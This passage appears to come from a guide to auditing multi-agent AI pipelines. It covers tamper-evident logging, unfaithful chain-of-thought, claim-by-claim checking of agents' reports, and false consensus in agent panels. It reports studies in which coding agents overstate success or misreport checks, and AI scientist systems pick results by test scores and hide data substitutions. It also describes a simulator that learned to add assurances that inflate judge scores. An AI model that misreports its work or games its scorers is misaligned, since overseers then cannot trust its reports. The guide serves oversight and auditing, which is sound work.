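These experiments measured agents' actions and did not collect explanations from them. But a summarizing agent that takes over a long run may also receive a compacted history. An agent in AppWorld could query the apps again for a fact that the summary had dropped, which a summarizing agent without tools can't do. The software should store both the full history before each compaction and the summary that replaced it. The auditor needs the full history to find out what happened and the summary to find out what information later agents received.

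### Making the log hard to alter

A complete record is of little use if somebody can rewrite it after a complaint. Engineers can make such changes detectable by combining several old techniques:

1. The log is *append-only*. It accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete existing ones, and no agent has permission to get round this.

2. For each entry, the logging software computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that a fixed procedure derives from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a sound procedure, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

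3. The software links the entries by including the previous hash in each calculation:

   hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

   H is the fixed procedure. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

4. The logging service *signs* each hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it. Agents can sign their own messages too, as they do in Du and Chen's auditing system.

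5. At regular intervals, the service sends the latest hash to somebody outside the company, such as the auditor.

Suppose the log of a refund run has 12 entries, and entry 7 contains checker 2's finding that the seller was not at fault. An employee later changes the finding to "at fault", so the hash of entry 7 no longer matches its text. If the employee controls the log and has the secret key, he can recompute and sign hashes 7 to 12, and the log will look consistent again. But the new hash 12 will differ from the copy that the auditor already holds.

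These techniques protect whatever the software logged, even if it is a reason that an agent invented. They don't reveal events that nobody logged, or the removal of entries added since the last hash went to the auditor. Omissions can be hard to notice. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments, saved states with identical hashes behaved differently from the original run in up to 20 of 24 cases, because the saved files left out the position of a random-number sequence. An auditor should therefore check the log for missing calls and transactions by comparing it with other records, such as the model provider's bills and the payment system's entries.

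### An agent's reasoning is testimony

The stored outputs will often include the agent's reasoning, because many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. This reasoning may be accurate and is worth having, but it needs support from other evidence, because even reasoning written before an action may not show what caused the action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision.

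Researchers can test this testimony by changing something in a model's input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change that altered the decision and omits one that didn't. For example, if an agent recommends a refund only when the customer's message is angry, a faithful explanation has to mention the anger.

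Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to their own earlier answers, doing so in 35.5% of cases. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend partly on how researchers count an acknowledgment. Young's results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of counting the same cases.

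How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor therefore can't apply one overall acknowledgment rate to every influence on a pipeline.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the models' reasoning with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

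| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, a reader of the answer alone would have missed an influence that appeared in the reasoning. The figures are rough because Young searched for keywords. Some keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", can turn up in long reasoning for unrelated reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Even so, the difference between the reasoning and the answer is large enough to justify storing the reasoning wherever the model's provider makes it available. In many pipelines the next agent receives only the answer, so the summarizing agent may never see the reasoning.

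An agent's recorded reason can also have been written after the action it explains. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a simulation of groups of agents in which the software sampled each action separately from the reason the agent had already written. If the two conflicted, the software discarded the reason and sometimes asked for a new one that fitted the action, which other agents then read. In 92,874 decisions where agents could see one another's reasons, the action contradicted the original reason 27.2% of the time. The software replaced the reason in 11.0% of decisions and left it blank in 16.2%. These rates result from the simulation's design and don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary pipelines. But any pipeline that retries an output until it passes a consistency check can produce post hoc reasons in the same way. Its log should keep the discarded drafts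 and show whether each reason came before or after the action.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make part of this record compulsory for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. A pipeline that screens job applicants would generally fall under these rules, but one that handles refunds for an online marketplace probably would not.

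In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these duties. The amending regulation, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The original date for the hiring pipeline and most other high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

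Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organization must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Cuatrecasas does not include this article in the part of the Act it describes as postponed, so the original date of August 2026 appears to stand. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

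The Act requires less than an audit needs. Article 12 refers to events in general terms and doesn't list full inputs, default rules or rejected options. Neither it nor Article 86 sets a test for whether an explanation names the true cause. The minimum retention period is also short, so an applicant might challenge a rejection a year later, when the company still has the letter but has lawfully deleted the log. A company that wants to be able to check its explanations should keep the full record until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

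## Check each claim of the final report against the record

Once the record is secure, an auditor can split the final report into separate claims and look in the record for the evidence behind each one. Reading the two side by side for a general impression is unreliable, because the report is one continuous story and the evidence against any part of it may be scattered across many pages of the trace.

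### The procedure

Take the refund run in which checkers 1 and 2 found the parcel late, checker 3 found it on time, and the count went two to one against the customer. Suppose the summarizing agent's letter reads: "We checked the courier's record and contacted the seller. All three of our checks found that your parcel arrived on time, and the seller posted it within two days. We have therefore refused the refund."

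1. *Split the report into claims.* Each claim should be something that could be true or false whatever the rest of the report contains. The letter's first sentence has two, because the pipeline could have looked up the courier's record without contacting the seller. Words like "therefore" and "because" also make claims, about causes.

2. *Find the evidence for each claim.* The best evidence is the original judgment or tool result, since a later message that repeats it may have changed it.

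3. *Compare scope, conditions and time.* The evidence must cover everything the claim covers, under the same conditions, and come from the right moment or version.

4. *Mark the claim* as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and note which entry in the trace settles it.

| Claim in the letter | What the trace contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline checked the courier's record | A lookup and its result, before the count | Supported |
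| It contacted the seller | A complete log with no message to the seller | Contradicted |
| All three checks found the parcel on time | One such finding, by checker 3 | Contradicted |
| The seller posted the parcel within two days | No posting date | Unresolved |
| The three findings led to the refusal | Two of the three findings do not exist | Contradicted |

The second mark depends on the log being complete. If the pipeline had stored only some of its messages, the claim about contacting the seller would be unresolved.

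*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases that show why the third step needs all three comparisons. One agent had to replace a text field with a dropdown menu. It changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text fields, so the evidence was too narrow in scope. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt, under conditions the test had not covered. A third agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though genuine, had examined the previous version.

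Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful. In the plugin case, an auditor working only from the trace would mark the test result as supported and the promise of a normal start as unresolved. The promise would be a fault in the report even if the plugin had started, because the agent presented it as settled without having established it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the 19-millisecond test, named the stand-in, and added that nobody had yet checked whether the plugin starts in the real program.

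### Genuine work with a false report

The same study is the most detailed study of such reports in everyday use. The researchers, from Peking University and Microsoft, used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They started with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Two of the researchers independently sorted 339 of these claims into eleven subtypes, with an average agreement score of 0.757, where 1 is perfect. They left out another 56 because the surviving records didn't show what state the work had been in.

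| Category | What was wrong with the claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | A number | 11 |
| | What the agent had done, or when | 13 |
| | The result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | The source of some information | 3 |
| | Which object the work or result belonged to | 13 |
| | Which version it belonged to | 12 |
| Overstated success (235) | Part of the work was missing or still faulty | 110 |
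| | The work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle | 71 |
| | An intermediate result served as proof that the whole thing worked | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations (42) | The cause lacked support | 25 |
| | The stated rule about how the software behaves was incorrect | 17 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the numbers add up to more than 339. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims, and in many of these cases the agent had done real work. In one case, an agent was working on a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked why. The agent eventually found that it had uploaded its work to the project's main repository instead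 of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request drew on, so it had not delivered the requested change.

An auditor who checked that report would find the merge, the tests and the upload in the trace. The 225 passing tests are a good reason to trust the code, but they don't show where the code went, and "Done" depended on that. A refund pipeline could make the same kind of mistake if it correctly approved a refund, credited it to the wrong order and told the customer the money was on its way.

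Cases that begin with a user's complaint can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out false claims nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each, 435 in all. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They did not count unresolved claims as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. The sample comes from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and it doesn't measure how often customer letters are wrong. Still, the result suggests that auditors should check reports routinely instead of waiting for a complaint.

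Software can do part of this work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each with the trace, guided by the categories in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and traces and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79%. The F1 score combines these two measures. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, it was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline.

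Since the model and the evidence were the same, the gain came from how the researchers had set up the check, though the experiment doesn't show whether the list of categories or the claim-by-claim format helped more. The score may also overstate FaithDetector's accuracy, because the researchers who labeled the claims had also devised its categories and could have missed the same errors. In one case, FaithDetector wrongly flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the command had succeeded and normally creates that file. An auditor can use such a detector to find claims worth examining, but should read the evidence before marking them.

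### When a lead agent reports for others

The SWE-chat reports mostly describe the reporting agent's own work, so the evidence for a claim is usually in that agent's trace. A lead agent that reports for a team has seen only what the other agents sent it, so its claims can agree with everything in its own trace and still be false.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. In one legal task, the lead agent had to compare an expert's market-share figures with other sources. Its memorandum listed the expert's report and a file of sales data as "not provided". A technical specialist had the report and a financial analyst had the sales data, but the lead had contacted neither. An auditor with only the lead's trace would mark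 the claim as supported, because the documents were missing from the lead's folder. To see that the team did have them, the auditor needs a list of what every agent held at the time.

In another run, a lead agent reported that a customer decision was still pending because four other agents had not issued their records. The lead had sent no messages to one of the four, the marketing agent, so it was blaming that agent for not supplying something it had never been asked for. An auditor can find this error in the message log in a minute by checking who asked for what as well as who answered.

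Lead agents also reported agreement that they had not verified. After a search for a football result, one lead wrote to a colleague, "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". This was true, but the lead had opened none of the articles and was relying on passages quoted by other agents. An auditor can confirm the claim only by finding the retrieved articles in those agents' traces. When agents discuss a question before they agree, the auditor must also check how they reached agreement. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent returned to a source to check a colleague's factual claim.

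Grading the finished work did not expose these faults. The memorandum that falsely called the expert report missing still scored 0.75 out of 1. A zoning report scored 0.91 despite making a similar false claim that an ordinance was missing. The only other agent in the run had the ordinance's text.

The study describes kinds of failure but gives no reliable rates for them. Its agents represented different people or organizations, and in some scenarios they were opponents with reasons to mislead each other. A marketplace's refund agents all work for one company. But the legal and customer-service teams also shared a goal, so rivalry can't explain the false reports of missing documents.

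*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lead agent passes on a subagent's mistake. Fourteen models summarized documents with the help of a subagent, which returned five sentences about each document but not the document itself. The researchers planted errors in those sentences, such as a claim that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is based on convolution rather than attention. The lead agents repeated the error in 40.1% of cases on average when it replaced a true claim, and in 27.3% when it was added alongside the true claims. In a harder test with questions about long documents, a false claim in the subagent's report determined the lead agent's answer 94.7% of the time.

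Some of this is expected, because the lead agents couldn't see the documents and had delegated the reading for that reason. But in the summary test, they also repeated 26.8% of the replacement errors on items they had answered correctly without help. Across the study's tools, some agents questioned the false material in their reasoning, or stated the right answer there, and then gave the user the false version. They rarely warned the user of the conflict. Telling the agents to verify what the tools returned reduced the problem but did not remove it.

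An auditor should trace each claim back to where it first entered the pipeline. Suppose the refund letter repeats a delivery date of 3 June from the intake agent's summary, but the courier's record has 8 June. The summary is evidence only of what the intake agent wrote. Tracing is faster if the lead names its sources. In one of the legal runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues collected, the lead listed which documents had come from which agent, so an auditor could have gone straight to the right trace.

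### What the report leaves out

Checking every claim in a report can't reveal what the report omits. To find omissions, the auditor has to list the failed attempts, discarded data, changed criteria and unanswered objections in the trace, then check whether they appear in the report.

Research on "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper, shows how much a final report can omit. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. The systems had to build a program that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes.

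Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, use the second (the *validation* data) to choose between versions, and measure the final version once on the third (the *test* data). Someone who tries many versions on the test data and reports only the best will get a score that is partly luck. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah checked whether the systems chose their results this way. For each system, they took 20 projects and picked five attempts from each that ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data. They gave each set of five to the component that decides which attempt the system will develop or report. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A component that ignored the test scores would have kept making the same choices.

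| Attempt chosen, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. Both systems followed the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst attempt almost half the time when that attempt's test score looked best. A paper could describe the chosen attempt correctly in every sentence and still mislead readers about how good the method was, because they wouldn't know that the system had picked the attempt partly for its test score.

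The papers also left out changes to the data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems data in which 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong, which limited an honest test score to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. Its code showed that it had often used only part of the data or made up a new set, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one of its 20 runs and made up a new set in another, and its papers disclosed neither change. According to the logs, it made up the set to speed up training or prototyping. The papers would have misled readers, though nothing in the experiment suggests that either system was trying to deceive anyone.

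Luo and colleagues tested what an auditor needs to catch such faults. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare, they planted it. A language model then judged each project, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
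| Faulty projects it caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did little better than chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but still flagged three in ten sound projects. The researchers also edited the logs to match some of the faults they had planted. A system that fails to log its discarded attempts would be harder to catch.

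Later studies found similar false reports in other kinds of agent work. Tang and others, whose data Yang, He and colleagues reused, found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems in developers' sessions with coding agents. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models tasks that depended on files or web sources they could not obtain. Some agents guessed or used a substitute, then reported the task as complete. Xu and colleagues count such a report as faithful if the agent discloses the substitution, which is a sensible rule for auditors too. They also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. When it raised an alarm, the system prompted the agent to review its history, which reduced false reports of completion by 40.6% on average.

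New evidence suggests that scoring can also encourage this behavior. Yang, He and colleagues describe a simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate. A company that scores its summarizing agent on customers' satisfaction with the letters could encourage something similar. The company also can't count on users to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users and found that they considered the most severe failures the hardest to spot.

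### When every claim is supported and the cause is still wrong

Suppose that in a different refund run, the courier's record shows on-time delivery. All three checkers recommend refusal, and each gives on-time delivery as its reason before the count. The letter reports all this accurately and completely. But the developers had included a sample case ending in refusal in the checkers' instructions. If the checkers copy that sample regardless of the courier's record, they would have recommended refusal for a late parcel too. The letter would then be a causally false account, even though the trace supports what it reports about the record, the recommendations and the stated reasons.

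The trace can't expose this, because it contains only what the checkers did with one record, not what they would have done with another. A fix that works may not establish the cause either. In another of the SWE-chat cases, an app played no sound. A subagent suggested that one component's output might not be receiving any audio, and the main agent's report stated as fact that the component produced a stream with no audio data. The main agent wrote replacement code that compiled, but this was no evidence of why the sound was missing. Later, bypassing a larger group of components restored the sound, which was consistent with the agent's explanation but also with a fault in any other part of the group.

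Certain wording suggests that a report has gone from describing events to explaining them without enough evidence. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding scheme for identifying this. The study used data from students' phones and wearables to find days on which a student had slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual. Three language models wrote 14,922 explanations of these days, and another model judged each explanation with 16 yes-or-no questions about whether it went beyond the data. Several of the questions apply directly to a pipeline's report. The examples below come from the refund and purchasing pipelines.

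| Question | Wording that should prompt a check |
|---|---|
| Does the report name a cause that the evidence doesn't support? | "The order went to B because A had warned of a delay" |
| Does it treat things that occurred together as cause and effect? | "Following A's warning, the pipeline chose B" |
| Does it add a mechanism that nobody observed? | "The warning lowered A's ranking" |
| Does it present speculation as settled? | "Clearly", "evidently", "the likely reason" |
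| Does it treat missing evidence as a sign that all was well? | "There were no problems with the seller" |
| Does it claim to know an inner state? | "The checker was worried about fraud" |

Unsupported causes were the most common fault. When the instructions set few limits, the judging model answered yes to between 30% and 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset. The explanations hardly ever put events in the wrong order, so an auditor who checks only the chronology would miss the most common fault.

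A cautiously worded claim can still go beyond the evidence. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "may suggest stress", which goes too far if the data contain nothing about stress. In one version of their experiment, they told the models to stay within the evidence and to use phrases such as "may suggest" when it was weak. This lowered the overall score for overreach by about 40%, but many explanations still went beyond the data. Giving the models more data did not reliably help. They suggest that extra detail can give a model more material for a plausible story, which is a reason to be cautious about agents that write summaries from the whole trace.

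The scheme has limits as an audit tool. Two of the researchers judged 100 explanations separately and disagreed on 25 of them about whether there was any overreach. The scheme also tests only whether the evidence supports a cause, not whether the cause is the true one. Nobody knew the true causes of the students' bad days. The scheme would therefore flag a correct explanation that lacked evidence, and it could pass the refund letter above because three recorded reasons appear to support the letter.

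An auditor should split each causal sentence into two claims, one about the reason the agents gave and one about what caused the decision. The trace can support the claim that each checker gave on-time delivery as its reason for refusing. Testing whether on-time delivery caused the refusal requires giving the same checkers a late parcel and seeing whether they still refuse.

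## Check whether a reported consensus came from the discussion

The refund checkers work separately, and a script counts their recommendations. In other pipelines, the agents discuss one another's answers and revise their own, and a summarizing agent then reports what "the panel concluded". That wording implies that the discussion led to the conclusion, but the panel may have had the same majority before the discussion, or the summarizing agent may have deferred to one agent's job title. In either case, the trace can still show an exchange of arguments that ended in agreement.

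### Six medical panels

The most detailed audit of such panels comes from medicine, where developers have modeled groups of agents on hospital case conferences. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines six designs with a method called MedAgentAudit. Three assign agents specialties such as radiology or surgery, one has safety supervisors review a preliminary diagnosis, and two have general medical agents debate. Five end with an agent that combines the opinions, and the sixth takes a vote weighted by confidence. Each design answered 100 multiple-choice questions for each of 24 combinations of question set and language model, for a total of 14,400 cases. Half of the question sets involved medical images.

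Collaboration made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over the 24 combinations, a single model answered about 74% of the questions correctly, and the six designs scored between 70% and 74%.

The researchers collected 3,600 discussion logs. GPT-5.2 labeled the failures it found in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted these labels into ten types. Two experts then independently labeled another 360 logs and found no failure outside the ten types. Their agreement averaged 0.76 out of 1. A reviewing agent built on Gemini-3-Flash then checked for each type of failure at fixed points during the 14,400 cases, without changing the runs.

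Four of the ten types concern how agents read the case and play their roles. Agents misread facts in 16.63% of cases and neglected the image or the question in 4.59%. In designs that choose specialties for each case, 22.71% of the assignments did not suit the question. In 42.73% of cases, an agent with a specialist role wrote nothing that required a specialist. The other six types concern the discussion and its conclusion. To validate the reviewing agent, medical experts judged 20 flagged and 20 unflagged cases for each type, with three experts on each case.

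| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags that experts confirmed, out of 20 | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats earlier views and adds nothing | 98.42% | 17 | 0.73 |
| The conclusion follows an agent's role or style, not the evidence (*authority bias*) | 28.76% | 13 | 0.48 |
| The concluding agent reverses itself between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 | 0.61 |
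| Agents leave a contradiction unresolved | 9.33% | 14 | 0.62 |
| The conclusion neglects contradictions among the reasons for it | 5.48% | 17 | 0.41 |
| An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 | 0.50 |

A summarizing agent can suppress a correct minority answer by counting votes instead of weighing arguments. In one case, agents were asked whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain). The radiology agent correctly answered that they were enlarged, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents answered that they were normal. The summarizing agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that expertise in imaging was relevant, but it chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported that answer, and it did not check the image again.

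Suppose the report had read, "The panel discussed the scan and concluded that the ventricles were normal." An auditor would find both the discussion and the conclusion in the trace, but the conclusion came from counting the agents' answers. If either of the two agents in the majority had answered differently, the count would have gone the other way.

Zhu and colleagues also count it as a failure when the summarizing agent simply follows the radiologist. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept their answer in the second round, and the summarizing agent adopted the answer of the agent labeled "Radiology". All the agents in a run were the same language model with different instructions, so the label was no evidence of better training. In both this case and the previous one, the summarizing agent should have gone back to the image.

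Agents can also agree on an answer for different reasons, which is how the doctrinal paradox arises. On a question about esophageal cancer, three agents chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes. The summarizing agent attributed the differences to terminology, and the answer was wrong.

### What the rates mean

The experts confirmed 152 of the reviewing agent's 200 flags, so about one in four was a false alarm. For authority bias, seven in 20 were false alarms. The experts also disagreed with one another most about the three failures that involve judging how an agent reached its conclusion. The 28.76% rate for authority bias is therefore rough and may well be too high.

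The reviewing agent seemed to miss very little, since the experts found only six failures among the 200 cases it had not flagged. But they checked only 20 unflagged cases for each type of failure, too few to rule out a low rate of misses, which matters when the failure is rare. If the agent had overlooked a suppressed minority in 3% of unflagged cases, a sample of 20 would more likely than not contain no example, yet the true rate would be about 50% higher than the rate estimated from the flags.

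The 98.42% figure for repetition needs the most care. Under its instructions, the reviewing agent counts any agreement that cites no specific evidence as repetition, and a single such contribution flags the whole case. The agent flagged 86.89% of individual contributions. At that rate, if each case had only two independent contributions, 98% of cases would contain at least one flag. Repetition is also not necessarily a mistake, since an agent that agrees with a correct answer may have nothing to add. In first-round reviews, the reviewing agent flagged repetition most often (91.1%) on the set of medical licensing questions that single models answered best.

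So the figure shows that one agent's agreement with another is rarely an independent opinion, not that 98% of the discussions went wrong. A check that flags nearly every case also doesn't help an auditor choose which ones to investigate. In one of the exceptions, a question about inserting breathing tubes aboard helicopters, an agent changed its answer after pointing out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes. The panel adopted the new answer, which was correct.

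Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias becomes more common as discussion continues, appearing in 35.30% of first-round syntheses and 68.75% of third-round ones. However, panels stop when they agree, so only 96 syntheses took place in the third round, compared with 4,802 in the first, and they came from the cases that had divided the agents. Harder cases could explain the rise even if longer discussion had no effect.

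### Debate against voting

If agents seldom add evidence, a panel's advantage might come from the number of answers it collects. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this with five copies of one model. They counted the copies' first answers, then let the copies debate and counted their answers again. The table gives average accuracy over seven question sets, for the version of the debate in which every agent sees all the others' answers.

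| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Majority after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Majority after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, voting accounted for the entire gain over a single agent, and debate then reduced that gain. For the Qwen model, the loss after two rounds came from the arithmetic set, where accuracy fell from 99% to 76%. On the other six sets, voting and two rounds of debate both averaged 73%, and debate did slightly better on some of them.

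Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the panel's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right. An agent's expected chance of being right after one round is then

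(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. A particular debate can drift toward the right answer or away from it, but the drifts cancel out on average. Voting does help, because the majority of five independent answers is right about 68% of the time. If debate made the five agents always agree, their majority would be right only 60% of the time, like a single agent.

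The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons for them. It also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent whose answers it reads. Under these assumptions, debate can't raise expected correctness. The proof doesn't rule out that an agent that considers the reasons could recognize a better argument.

Later work has looked for conditions under which debate does help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) identifies two changes: making the first answers more varied, which gives the panel a better chance of starting with the right one, and weighting answers by confidence, which makes expected accuracy rise if agents are more confident when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and others that debate beats voting under different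 assumptions.

Experimental results are also mixed on whether debate beats voting. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over voting with the model Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain with Qwen3-4B. In *MADA-RL* (2026), small models trained for debate did much worse when the researchers removed debate rounds. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) found that voting improved little beyond four agents, while debate methods gained more from extra agents, though not consistently. Voting also has a weakness, since majorities can lock in wrong answers when the agents' errors are highly correlated, according to a proof by Estornell and Liu cited in *Minority Sentinel* (2026). An auditor therefore can't assume that a discussion helped or was useless without testing the pipeline in question.

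### Whether the messages had any effect

Even a changed answer doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by having agents reconsider a question as many times as in the debate without seeing one another's answers. The study used 2,400 questions, three agents per debate and three fairly small models.

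In one test, researchers stopped each agent just after it had read the others' messages and made it answer before it wrote any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answers in debate, this early answer matched the final one in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% in the control, so the messages clearly had an effect. But in roughly half or more of the changes, the agent was already set to give its new answer before it wrote the argument for it. A reader of the transcript would take that argument as the reason for the change, when it may be a post hoc justification.

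Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point with two of the models, and by an inconclusive half a point with the third. It also raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with the control. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the panel settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

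effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. The three agents count as three effective voters if they are right or wrong independently (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions that had divided the agents at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

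Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, separated the effect of arguments from that of verdicts. Seven models from seven companies judged whether pieces of computer code were correct. After one round of debate, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Shu then repeated the second judgment with less information:

| What the judges saw before judging again | Share of the rise in unanimity that this reproduced |
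|---|---|
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with standard justifications | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts without reasons | 91.5% |

Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on argument, and much of it did not depend on other judges. The full debate raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than the real verdicts alone did. Debate also removed dissent that had been a useful warning of errors. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 pieces of code because a judge's response was unreadable. The judges had disagreed more about those, so these figures describe the easier cases.

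Other agents' reasoning can still influence a model. When Batra and colleagues showed one model either the other agents' reasoning or only their answers, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on its preferences. This is compatible with Shu's result, since reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, and the two studies measured different things.

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B debated 50 opinion questions. They reported strong agreement with the other agent in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the panel, when told to seek common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when told to test each other's positions. Yet in every type of panel, agents' final choices matched their first choices more than 90% of the time.

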